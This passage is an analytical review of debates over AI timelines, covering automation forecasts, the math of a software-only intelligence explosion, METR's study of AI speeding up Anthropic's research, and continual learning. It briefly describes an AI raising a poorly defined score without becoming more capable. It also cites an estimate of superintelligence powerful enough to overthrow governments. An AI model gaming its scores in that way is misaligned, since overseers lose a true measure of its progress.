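Besiroglu attributed this to evolution. People have had advanced language for perhaps 100,000 years, and chess and mathematics for far less. Evolution has had little time to make us good at them, so a machine doesn't have to be very good to beat us. Perception and movement are much older, so we are harder to match at those. Skill at competitive programming also usually comes with many other abilities in people, but less reliably in AI. Besiroglu noted that the model that was perhaps best at programming contests wasn't the best at helping people write code.

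Erdil's example was Claude, Anthropic's model, playing an old Pokémon game. Claude could probably give decent directions to a player stuck in Mount Moon, a cave in the game, yet it got stuck there itself for 48 hours. It had the knowledge but didn't act on it, and Erdil doubted that connecting knowledge to action would be easy. If he was right, even spectacular results in mathematics would bring full automation only a little closer.

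Patel objected that animals can see and move but can't make a plan for an unfamiliar place and carry it out. If long-term planning separates people from animals, he argued, it evolved recently, so by Besiroglu's own reasoning AI should pick it up fast. Erdil replied that animals do pursue long-term goals, and that people pulled ahead mainly because language and culture let them learn from one another. He thought AI with the abilities of animals might already amount to AGI.

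The reply is plausible for perception and movement, but less convincing for a six-month software project, because no animal does anything much like that. Moravec's paradox is therefore a better reason to expect slow progress in robotics than to expect slow automation of remote work, and Erdil's 2045 date was for remote work.

### Counting capabilities and computing power

Erdil told Patel that nobody can simply extend a trend to full automation. AI had automated so little of the economy that extending that trend would give centuries. He proposed counting the big capabilities that AI had gained and those it still lacked, and Besiroglu did the sum:

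1. In about ten years, the computing power used to train the largest models had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten).
2. In that time AI had gained roughly three big capabilities, namely playing complex games, using language, and abstract reasoning with coding and mathematics. That is about one for every three years, or for every three orders of magnitude.
3. AI might still lack three more, which he gave as coherence over very long periods, the ability to act independently, and a full understanding of images and other media.
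4. Energy and chip production left room for three or four more orders of magnitude. Beyond that, AI would take up a sizeable share of world output.

At the old rate, three more capabilities would need nine orders of magnitude more computing power, and the remaining room for growth is enough for about one. At three years each, the three capabilities would arrive around 2034. Besiroglu doubted that estimate because computing power had grown unusually fast and couldn't keep doing so. At its past pace, it would use up the remaining room in about three or four years. The other capabilities would then have to come from slower growth in computing power or from better algorithms. Neither man said how long that would take, so this calculation is a reason to expect a date later than 2034, but it doesn't produce 2045.

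Someone who treats coherence and independence as one capability would also count only two left to find. Patel pointed out that turning a language model into a chatbot had taken about 1% more computing power, and that reasoning had also taken little extra computing power, so agency might be the same. Besiroglu answered that reasoning only looked easy because of everything developers had built before it, and that in 2015 it would have seemed impossible. That is fair, but it does little to support his count, because developers had already built all those things by 2025 and agency might need little more.

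Erdil's bar of "literally everything" also lengthens his timeline. He set it that high because he thinks people underestimate how much a job contains. Booking flights takes up a small part of a travel agent's day, so software that books flights doesn't replace the agent. Patel said that other computer work is made up of tasks like booking a flight. Erdil compared this to saying that everything we do is just moving parts of the body, when the hard part is putting the movements together.

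Nine days after the interview came out, Erdil (2025) published *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, which contains two calculations that do lead to a date. In the first, he estimated that the world pays about $20 trillion a year for work that people can do remotely. The chipmaker Nvidia's revenue would reach that level in seven or eight years if it kept growing at its recent average rate. Erdil expected growth to slow, as it did for internet companies after 2000, and assumed the growth rate would fall by about 30% with each doubling.

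He wrote that the exact figure wasn't essential and that any slowdown would give a timeline of several decades. That doesn't seem right. Suppose Nvidia needs seven more doublings and the first takes a year. If its growth rate falls by 30% with each doubling, all seven take 26 years, but at 20% they take 15, and at 10% only ten. Erdil himself put the chance of full automation within ten years at about 30%.

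His second calculation compares chips with brains. He assumed that AI would at first need at least as much computing power as the people it replaces, and that a brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, which puts all the world's brains together at about 10^25. In late 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together could perform 4 × 10^21, equal to about four million brains. If chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate, $10 trillion a year would buy 10^26 in 20 years, about ten times the total for all human brains.

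Futurists have used this kind of reasoning before. According to Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Ray Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that human-level AI would arrive in 2029, based on an estimate of the brain's computing power and the falling price of computing. Erdil's date is later partly because he assumes there must be enough chips to match everyone on Earth. His own argument requires fewer, since most people don't have jobs they could do remotely.

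### The growth both pairs expect

The two pairs had similar expectations for the time after AI takes over most work, though headlines about 2027 and 2045 obscured this. Erdil and Besiroglu, the supposed sceptics, forecast economic growth of 30% a year instead of about 3%. At that rate, an economy doubles in under three years rather than 23.

Besiroglu gave Patel a rough calculation. Nvidia's H100 chip costs about $30,000 and performs about as many operations a second as a brain. If it could run software as good as a brain's, it could earn a human wage of $50,000 to $100,000 a year and pay for itself within months. Owners could spend the earnings on more chips, so the AI workforce might double in about a year. The calculation probably underestimates the doubling time, because it leaves out electricity and buildings and keeps wages constant while the number of workers multiplies. Economists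 object that growth would be limited by whatever AI can't speed up. Besiroglu accepted that such bottlenecks exist but wanted to know how large they are, since a doubling time of two or even five years would still be explosive. Erdil took regulation more seriously and thought a 10 or 20% chance that it would prevent explosive growth was reasonable.

He also seems to have expected a delay between the automation of remote work and faster economic growth. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, his median date for US growth above 5% was 2055 to 2060, at least ten years after his date for remote work.

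Alexander and Kokotajlo expected physical growth to be faster still. In their scenario, factories produce a million robots a month about a year after superintelligence arrives. Alexander based the one-year estimate on the Second World War, when American car companies took about three years to convert their factories and reach a bomber an hour. He guessed that superintelligent AI could manage a similar conversion three times faster. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* has AI automating most of the economy by about 2029.

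Patel thought robots could not keep an economy going without people until about 2040. Kokotajlo answered that they agreed on the core model, since both expected AI to learn by building things and running experiments, and differed only over whether this would take one year or ten. The factor of three is the weak point here because it is a guess, and because robots need advanced chips. Erdil stressed in his own interview that the supply chain for such chips draws on materials from all over the world.

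### Which comes first

The two pairs disagreed much more about the order of events. In *AI 2027*, AI automates AI research first, inside data centres, and the rest of the economy changes afterwards. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* explains that this route is appealing because AI becomes superintelligent before it has to deal with slow things such as building factories and getting permits. Erdil expected the reverse. He thought research was about as hard to automate as other remote work, and that AI would need the chips and data of a much larger economy to keep improving quickly.

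The difference explains much of the gap between their dates. Alexander told Patel that it might help to think of the team's timelines as 2070 or 2100, with the last 50 to 70 years of progress squeezed into 2027 and 2028 because AI does the research. Without that acceleration, his date would be later than Erdil's.

Other kinds of progress would therefore be weaker evidence than they might seem. Besiroglu gave OpenAI perhaps a 40% chance of reaching $100 billion in revenue, and said that this wouldn't change his mind much, though $500 billion would. But a company could earn either sum by selling useful tools without coming any closer to automating its own research.

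Erdil gave about a 10% chance that, for at least a few months in the next decade, algorithms would improve ten times faster while the stock of chips no more than doubled. Patel also asked how likely such a software-only intelligence explosion would be if AGI did arrive in 2027. Besiroglu called the probability "quite high", because computing power couldn't have grown enough by then to produce AGI without one.

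## Whether AI that does AI research would speed itself up

In his answer about 2027, Besiroglu assumed a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI. A strong enough loop would lead to a software-only intelligence explosion, while a weak one would only give AI research a useful boost.

### Shulman's case for the loop

Carl Shulman set out the argument to Patel in June 2023. He started with computer chips because economists had good data on them. Over the period he used, computing power per dollar rose a millionfold, while the research workforce needed to keep up the pace rose 18-fold. A millionfold rise is about 20 doublings and an 18-fold rise is just over four, so each doubling of the workforce came with four to five doublings of computing power. Some people take the workforce figure alone as a sign that progress will slow to a stop.

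If AI does chip research, twice the computing power can run twice as many researchers, whereas better chips don't add to the supply of human chip designers. The supply of AI researchers then grows faster than the difficulty of the work, and each doubling of computing power comes sooner than the last.

Shulman expected software to matter more than hardware, because a better training method can run on every existing chip at once, while a better chip design only helps chips made afterwards. He cited earlier work on software by Besiroglu, now one of the sceptics. The workforce had taken several years to double, while other estimates had the efficiency of algorithms doubling in less than a year.

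Shulman said AI would begin to speed up AI research well before it matched people. If software efficiency doubles every eight months and AI then makes researchers 50 to 100% more productive, the doubling time might fall to four months, and the improved AI might raise productivity by 200%. The AI could help despite many weaknesses because it costs little enough to use in bulk. A company could run a weak model thousands of times and take a majority vote, or have it write and check practice problems for its successor. Shulman said human-level AI would arrive "deep, deep into an intelligence explosion". By then, he said, tens of millions of new chips a year could each do the work of 40 or more people, in a field that employed tens of thousands.

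### The condition for acceleration

Whether AI that does AI research would speed itself up depends on how much harder each improvement is than the last. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort.

When efficiency doubles, the same chips do twice as much research. The next doubling, however, takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort. Dividing the extra effort by the extra research capacity gives the length of each doubling relative to the previous one:

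2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

This is less than one only if r is greater than one. In other words, each doubling of research effort must yield more than one doubling of software efficiency. If the first doubling takes eight months, the next two take this long:

| r | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 months | 32 months |
| 1 | 8 months | 8 months |
| 2 | 5.7 months | 4 months |
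| 4 | 4.8 months | 2.8 months |

With r at 2, the doubling times never add up to more than 27 months, however many doublings there are. Software can't improve without limit, so r must fall at some point, and the argument is about how many doublings happen before it does.

The historical figures put r well above one, but they overstate it because part of the progress they measure came from more computing power rather than from researchers' work. In the years Shulman described, spending on computing for large AI models doubled about every six months. He acknowledged that this growth accounted for some of the apparent software progress, since more computing power lets researchers run more experiments and some methods only help in larger models.

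### The stages in AI 2027

Kokotajlo's team estimated how much this loop would speed up research in a supplement to *AI 2027* on take-off speed. The speed-up again refers to progress in algorithms, and the last column shows how long a year's worth of ordinary progress would take at that rate.

| Stage | Research speed-up | Time for a year of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 10 weeks |
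| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 2 weeks |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | A day and a half |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | Under 4½ hours |

A superhuman AI researcher can do the job of the best human AI researcher, but faster, and is cheap enough for a company to run many copies. The team estimated how long people would need to get from each stage to the next, then adjusted for how much AI would speed up the work. For example, a step that would take people five years would take four months if AI made the work 15 times faster on average.

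The supplement's first figure is close to the scenario's fourfold speed-up for automated coders, and it is modest for a workforce that large. The later figures rest on a much stronger assumption, that AI which is better at choosing experiments can get hundreds of times as much progress out of a limited supply of chips.

### The limit set by computing power

AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models, which takes chips. Economists often describe a process that needs two inputs with this formula:

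Y = (aC^p + (1 − a)L^p)^(1/p)

Here Y is research output, C is computing power for experiments and L is research labour, whether human or AI. The weight a sets how much computing power matters relative to labour, and p sets how well one can replace the other. If p is 1, either can fully replace the other. As p approaches 0, adding labour always raises output, but by less and less. If p is below 0, the scarcer input limits output, however much of the other is added.

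If p is negative and C stays at 1, L^p shrinks towards zero as L grows without limit, so output approaches a ceiling of a^(1/p). With a at 0.5, the ceiling is 2 if p is −1 and 16 if p is −0.25. The table gives research output for different amounts of labour, relative to output when C and L are both 1.

| Research labour | p = −1 | p = −0.25 | p close to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
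| 100 times | 2.0 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 8.3 | 32 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 16 | No limit |

If p is −1, the loop is nearly over once AI has multiplied research labour by ten. To reach the 2,000 in *AI 2027* with the same weights and the same chips, p would have to be about −0.09 or closer to zero. The result therefore depends heavily on p, which nobody has measured well. AI companies have added researchers and chips together for more than a decade, so their records contain hardly any cases in which labour grew enormously while computing power stayed the same. The rows for small amounts of labour are also close together, so a modest speed-up in real research is little help in predicting what happens later.

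Erdil and Besiroglu's main objection in April 2025 was that AI would need the chips and data of a larger economy. Besiroglu compared talk of an intelligence explosion to calling the Industrial Revolution a horsepower explosion. Mechanical power surged, but many other things had to change along with it.

The objection also makes the condition for acceleration stricter. When p is close to 0 and a is 0.5, doubling the labour multiplies output by only 1.4, so r has to exceed 2 rather than 1. When p is below 0, the loop always runs down if the number of chips stays fixed, because output approaches a ceiling while the work keeps getting harder. But software might become thousands of times more efficient before that happens.

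A good reply is that better software lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips. If they find a training method that is twice as efficient, they can train twice as many models of a given ability. C then grows along with the software, and the condition goes back towards r greater than 1. This works for ideas that researchers can test on small models, but less well for ideas that can be proven only in the largest training runs, because companies tend to use efficiency gains to make those runs more ambitious. Better judgment would help too, since a researcher who picks the right experiment first doesn't have to run the others. Both replies suggest that counting chips alone overstates the bottleneck, though neither gives a value for p.

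### Kokotajlo and Erdil face to face

In November 2026 Patel recorded Kokotajlo and Erdil together. In the notes to Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he wrote that he had expected a debate but they agreed on much more than he had thought. Erdil, by then a researcher at Google DeepMind, said the main difference between them was how much each believed in the software-only explosion.

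He defined it more strictly than most people do. Under his definition, computing power is fixed, and the amount of data not generated by AI is roughly fixed. AI then gets better at using these resources for research, and the loop continues "for many orders of magnitude before it fizzles out". The result might be ten years of progress in six months. Erdil put the chance of this in the next three years at 10 to 20%, because he didn't think the evidence justified more. He thought Kokotajlo's figure was over 50%.

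Kokotajlo explained his figure by saying that AI companies were slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, though it might take until 2028 or 2029. He thought progress would probably accelerate a lot after that. He expected the faster research to remove weaknesses that sceptics regard as fundamental, such as how much data models need to learn something.

The formula matters for the second step. Full automation makes L enormous, but research may not accelerate if C limits it. Someone could accept Kokotajlo's date for automation and still think the explosion would end after a few doublings.

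Much of the gap between Erdil's and Kokotajlo's timelines comes from this question. Erdil expected that within a year AI would beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed, yet his median for full automation was 2040. He expects rapid progress at roughly the pace that chips, data and human effort allow, whereas Kokotajlo expects AI to exceed that pace. Erdil would have to give up his 2040 date if he came to believe in an intelligence explosion.

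The two didn't consider 20% and 50% very far apart. Both thought that even at 20%, governments and companies need a plan they don't have. Paul Christiano's estimate falls between theirs. In a Dwarkesh Podcast interview released eleven days earlier, he gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down. Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board and was speaking as a private citizen.

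### Mathematics as a preview

Patel had come to agree with Kokotajlo on this question shortly before. His argument in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) starts from how fast AI improved at mathematics. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025, they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026, OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours.

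Patel accepted that AI is better at settling well-defined questions than at coming up with new theories. He quoted the philosopher Toby Ord, who had written that there was little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or opening up new fields. But Patel thought this limitation would matter less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians mostly want understanding, so they value a proof of an obscure conjecture for the ideas it leads to. An AI company wants a training method that works, even if no one understands why, so an AI that could work through a long list of well-defined problems would be worth a fortune to it.

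Patel's example was the transformer, the neural-network design behind LLMs, which Google researchers published in 2017. Sholto Douglas had told him how someone could have invented it two years earlier, because many researchers had already seen the advantages of attention, its central mechanism. Patel thought a lot of AI research is like this. It takes persistence and a wide knowledge of related ideas, and AI has shown plenty of both in mathematics.

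The comparison is strong evidence about research labour, but much weaker evidence about computing power. If AI can solve problems that mathematicians couldn't solve for decades, it is hard to argue that the thinking AI research requires is far beyond it. But a computer can check a finished proof with little computation, so a mathematical AI can try thousands of approaches and discard the failures. In AI research, checking an idea often means training a model. Progress in mathematics depends almost entirely on L, so the comparison does little to answer Erdil's objection, which concerns C.

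Patel also cited the companies' own figures. Among OpenAI's researchers, the heaviest tenth of users increased their use of internal coding agents from about $1,000 to over $7,000 a day during the summer of 2026. Anthropic reported that its model Claude was leading more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. These figures show that researchers quickly handed over a lot of work to AI, but they don't measure how much faster the models are improving as a result.

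### Whether anyone can check AI research

Cindy Wu, a reader, argued that Patel's essay skipped the hard part, which is defining the score that an AI is meant to raise. An AI can't work on a score until somebody has defined it, and if the definition is poor, the AI will find ways to raise the score without becoming more capable. Wu thinks most of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into scores that are hard to game.

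In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel first replied that researchers already have a good score for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. This score, called pretraining loss, measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. He also suggested tests that don't depend on any particular method, such as how fast an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

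Loss is easy to check, but Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Loss can therefore leave out a lot of progress. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's data show little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. An AI system doing research and rewarded only for lower loss would have had no reason to invent reasoning models, the biggest advance of that period.

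Patel's second reply deals with this better. He said that good learning methods work beyond the tests used to develop them. Researchers built the transformer to improve translation, and it also turned out to be good at generating images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding, and the models became useful in many other fields. If that pattern continues, researchers can use several imperfect scores for general intelligence instead of a perfect one, as long as the scores are hard to improve all at once without real progress.

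Wu had also said that much of the work is making data. Patel agreed that data matter a lot. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, had compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. But the data had improved mainly through better filtering and ways of generating artificial text, which AI researchers do without expert help from other fields. That is a fair answer for pretraining, but it doesn't settle the matter for the skills that companies now teach by reinforcement learning, where somebody has to build the tasks and decide what counts as doing them well.

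Another reader said AI wasn't doing what Patel described, and asked whether he had a real job in which he used it every day. Patel mostly agreed that AI falls short, saying it is still worse than people at almost everything. He said GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't replace his video editor. But he claimed that AI could become very good at AI research first, and that this research would then produce AI with general ability. He imagined as much progress in one year as there had been between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

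John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder (not Carl Shulman), had described an obstacle to this in September. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, the host asked three researchers to suppose that superintelligence still hadn't transformed the world by 2036, and to name the most likely technical reason. Schulman, now chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, said that each new model amazes people for about a month and then starts to feel dumb. He said the things it does worst then hold researchers back, particularly its judgment and its ability to check its own work. He added that a model that writes vastly more code than a person doesn't make anyone 100 times more productive.

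Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of Zyphra, which develops open-source models, described a scenario in which AI excels at anything people can turn into a benchmark but a gap between benchmarks and reality persists. He thought this unlikely because models trained by reinforcement learning already carry some skills over to new tasks. Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at Baseten, questioned whether hundreds of thousands of copies of an AI slightly better than every human researcher would necessarily outweigh all other bottlenecks. He thought this depended on how far the current approach, transformers plus reinforcement learning, falls short of the best learner a chip could run.

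Schulman's point is the most awkward for Patel because it applies to AI research as well as to other work. If an AI does nine tenths of a project a hundred times faster and people do the rest at their usual speed, the whole project goes only about nine times faster. The speed-up gets much larger only when AI also takes over the last tenth, which may be the part nobody knows how to score.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

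Until late 2026, people on both sides had to argue mostly from models and analogies. On 5 November METR published the first detailed outside study of whether AI was speeding up research at a leading company. Anthropic gave METR internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on the study and held about 15 interviews with staff. METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models.

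Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that a program or a language model can grade. The team said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR plotted the scores of released and unreleased models over time and found that they had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, its estimates ranged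 from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted about equally well. With models from all developers included, the estimate fell to 1.4.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, didn't explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher said that colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

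METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which are needed to estimate r and p. METR did report finding no bottleneck likely to stop further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). This may be the study's most important finding for testing Erdil's objection, but outsiders can't check it.

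There is some reason to trust METR's conclusions, since METR kept control of them and they were unflattering to Anthropic. The company had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's view that this public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". METR calculated from the private version of the report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

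### What a doubled pace implies

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the work of researchers. Cotra (2026) estimated how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and saw only the public version. The estimate has three steps:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. If the second keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve about two and a half to three times as fast to double the total. Cotra used two to three, to allow for uncertainty.
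2. Algorithms in turn come from labour and experiments. If these matter equally and p is close to 0, output rises with the square root of labour. Labour therefore has to rise by the square of two to three, or about four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the requirement keeps rising. After several months it might be around ten times.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. That fits Cotra's estimate well, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. Another METR researcher, Kwa (2026), used Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He calculated that this implied researchers were more than twice as productive, provided that the code was as good and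 as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagreed with the assumptions. His result supports a real speed-up and is compatible with a tenfold one, but it doesn't confirm Cotra's figure.

Cotra's first step allows a rough comparison with *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's team assumes that progress comes equally from algorithms and computing power. On that assumption, a doubled overall pace means that algorithms are improving three times as fast, a rate the fictional OpenBrain reaches in January 2027. Anthropic would then be a few months ahead of the scenario, and Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the study the same way in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If the overall pace were only 1.3 times as fast, METR's low figure, algorithms would be improving 1.6 times as fast, about the scenario's level for early 2026.

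The same arithmetic bears on the computing bottleneck. If p were −1 and a were 0.5, no amount of AI labour could more than double research output on a given stock of chips. A threefold improvement in algorithms would rule out those values, unless Anthropic had also greatly increased its computing power for experiments, but a 1.6-fold improvement would not. METR's central estimate therefore counts against the most pessimistic view of the bottleneck, but its range is wide enough that this view could still be correct. A speed-up of two or three would also be consistent with either a ceiling of 16 or no ceiling.

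It also surprised some people who had thought hard about the question. Ryan Greenblatt, whose ARC experiment had impressed Chollet, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Cotra wrote that if the acceleration feeds on itself, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But this assumes the feedback is already strong enough to keep accelerating progress. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

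A sceptic could also explain the doubled pace without a feedback loop. In a later comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that OpenAI's models had started to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents for that, because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. If so, each company has sped up once, at different times, rather than the whole frontier speeding up twice.

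The late-start explanation fits the public scores well, including the drop from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR added other developers' models. It is also compatible with METR's view that something besides AI helped in late 2025. METR's claim that AI had become the main cause by October 2026 relies on redacted evidence. A late start would not easily explain a second increase in Anthropic's pace during 2027.

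### OpenAI's loss curve

Later in November, OpenAI published a different kind of evidence, the pretraining losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. It measured them all on the same unseen text from its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown instead, since each further drop in loss usually takes many times more computing power than the last.

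The timing is consistent with AI having begun to speed up its own development, but OpenAI's history could also explain it. In *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) noted that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. Its president, Greg Brockman, had described the model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ideas that people had come up with, and then used chips that were already available for a larger training run. A backlog can produce a steep fall only once, so if this explanation is right, the curve will soon flatten.

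There are also doubts about the measurement. OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of text, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures don't correct for a change in how its models split text into pieces. Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

The break in the loss curve also has no counterpart in two broader indices of what models can do. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a hypothesis that METR put forward on 5 December to explain the mismatch. Models may differ in how much they gain from writing more text before they answer, which pretraining loss doesn't capture. If so, a company could get much better at pretraining while its finished models improved much more slowly, so the sevenfold figure can't stand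 in for the research speed-up in *AI 2027*.

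## Whether models must learn on the job: the continual learning argument

LLMs don't learn from their own work. If AI does speed up AI research, this is one weakness that research could try to remove. A company trains a model, freezes its weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) and runs identical copies for everyone. A copy that has spent a day on somebody's project has no information about it the next morning unless it gets notes. The missing ability, called continual learning, is to keep what is learned during use and build on it.

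In "Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner" (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2025), Patel argued that this gap would hold AI back for years, using evidence from his own office.

### Patel's attempts to automate his podcast

Patel had spent over a hundred hours building LLM tools for the podcast. He wanted them to turn automatic transcripts into readable prose, pick clips to post and help him draft essays. These are short tasks with text as both input and output, so LLMs should have been good at them. He rated their work five out of ten, and it didn't improve. His human editors had improved over months by noticing what the audience liked and thinking about their mistakes, but with a model he could only keep rewriting the instructions.

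Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A child normally learns by blowing into the instrument, listening and adjusting. Suppose instead that the teacher sends each student away after the first mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next student, who has never held a saxophone, reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Patel thinks no notes could be good enough for that student to succeed.

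The analogy works best for skills that are hard to put into words, and a lot of office work isn't like that. When Patel used a model to help with essays, its first suggestions were bad, but they became good after he rewrote a few paragraphs and showed it the results. It had picked up his style, but lost it when the session ended. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, summarizes long sessions so that it can continue them. Patel found that it would then undo an improvement he had worked hard on with it, because the summary had left out the reason for the change.

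He concluded that if AI progress stopped in mid-2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. Douglas and Bricken had told him that all white-collar work could be automated within five years even if progress stopped.

In a reply under the essay, Ryan Greenblatt agreed with much of it but thought something other than an inability to learn on the job held models back at most useful tasks. In software engineering, models couldn't yet match what a person does in three hours, too short a time for on-the-job learning to matter much. Coding agents have since taken over far more work without learning from it in Patel's sense, so Greenblatt seems to have been right about programming.

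Patel's work has changed less. He still needs his video editor, though his team gives some chores to AI. According to a sponsor's ad in one of his September episodes, an agent called Grok Bot reads the transcript of each rough cut and matches his notes to the moments they refer to.

### Memory, few examples and transfer

People use "continual learning" loosely for several abilities. Suppose Patel tells a new editor that he dislikes clips that open with a question. If the editor still remembers this a month later, they have lasting memory. If they needed to hear it only once, they have high sample efficiency, meaning they learn from little data. If they also cut the opening question from a trailer, though Patel mentioned only clips, they have transferred the lesson to a new task.

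An AI system can have one of these without the others. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes LLMs picking up a new pattern within a session from a handful of examples, often about as efficiently as people do. This in-context learning doesn't change the model's weights. By contrast, the code editor Cursor has a model that predicts a programmer's next edit, and it keeps updating that model's weights according to which suggestions people accept. But the model learns from over 400 million requests a day, all of which train the same skill.

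Ilya Sutskever was mainly concerned with transfer. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, recorded in November 2025, he told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this the most fundamental problem. He described a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second would have the better career. Sutskever said models are like the first student, only more so, because companies train them on every contest problem they can find and then generate more.

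Patel asked why models need so much more data than people and are so much harder to teach. Senior researchers can teach juniors by showing them code and explaining their own thinking, without designing a reward for each step. Sutskever answered that people have a reliable sense of how well they are doing. A teenager learning to drive notices mistakes immediately and is ready after about ten hours. The equivalent in reinforcement learning is a value function, which estimates partway through a task how well it is going. Without one, a model can work through thousands of steps and learn nothing until somebody scores the final answer. Sutskever thought a value function would make training faster but wouldn't by itself fix poor generalization.

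Sutskever accepted that people learn to see and move quickly because evolution gave them a head start, but he argued that mathematics and coding are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. He inferred that people have a better way of learning than models do. Besiroglu had used the same point about mathematics to explain why machines overtake us at it so easily. The two arguments are compatible, since people may learn mathematics from few examples and still end up worse at it than machines.

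Sutskever said he had ideas about the underlying principle but couldn't discuss them, so outsiders can't judge whether his company is close to a solution. GPT-6 Astra has since played the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 efficiently, which weakens his claim as it applies to short tasks. But those games don't test whether a model gets better at a job over several months.

He also questioned AGI as a goal. He said a person isn't an AGI by the usual definition, because each of us lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on continual learning instead. He imagined superintelligence as a brilliant, eager 15-year-old who goes out and learns to be a programmer or a doctor. If he is right, counting the skills models still lack, as Erdil and Besiroglu did, is a poor way to estimate when AGI will arrive, because one better learning method could give models many of those skills.

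### Longer context

The simplest remedy is to keep all of a model's work in its context, the text it can take into account at once. If a new employee needs six months to become useful, perhaps a model's context could hold six months of work.

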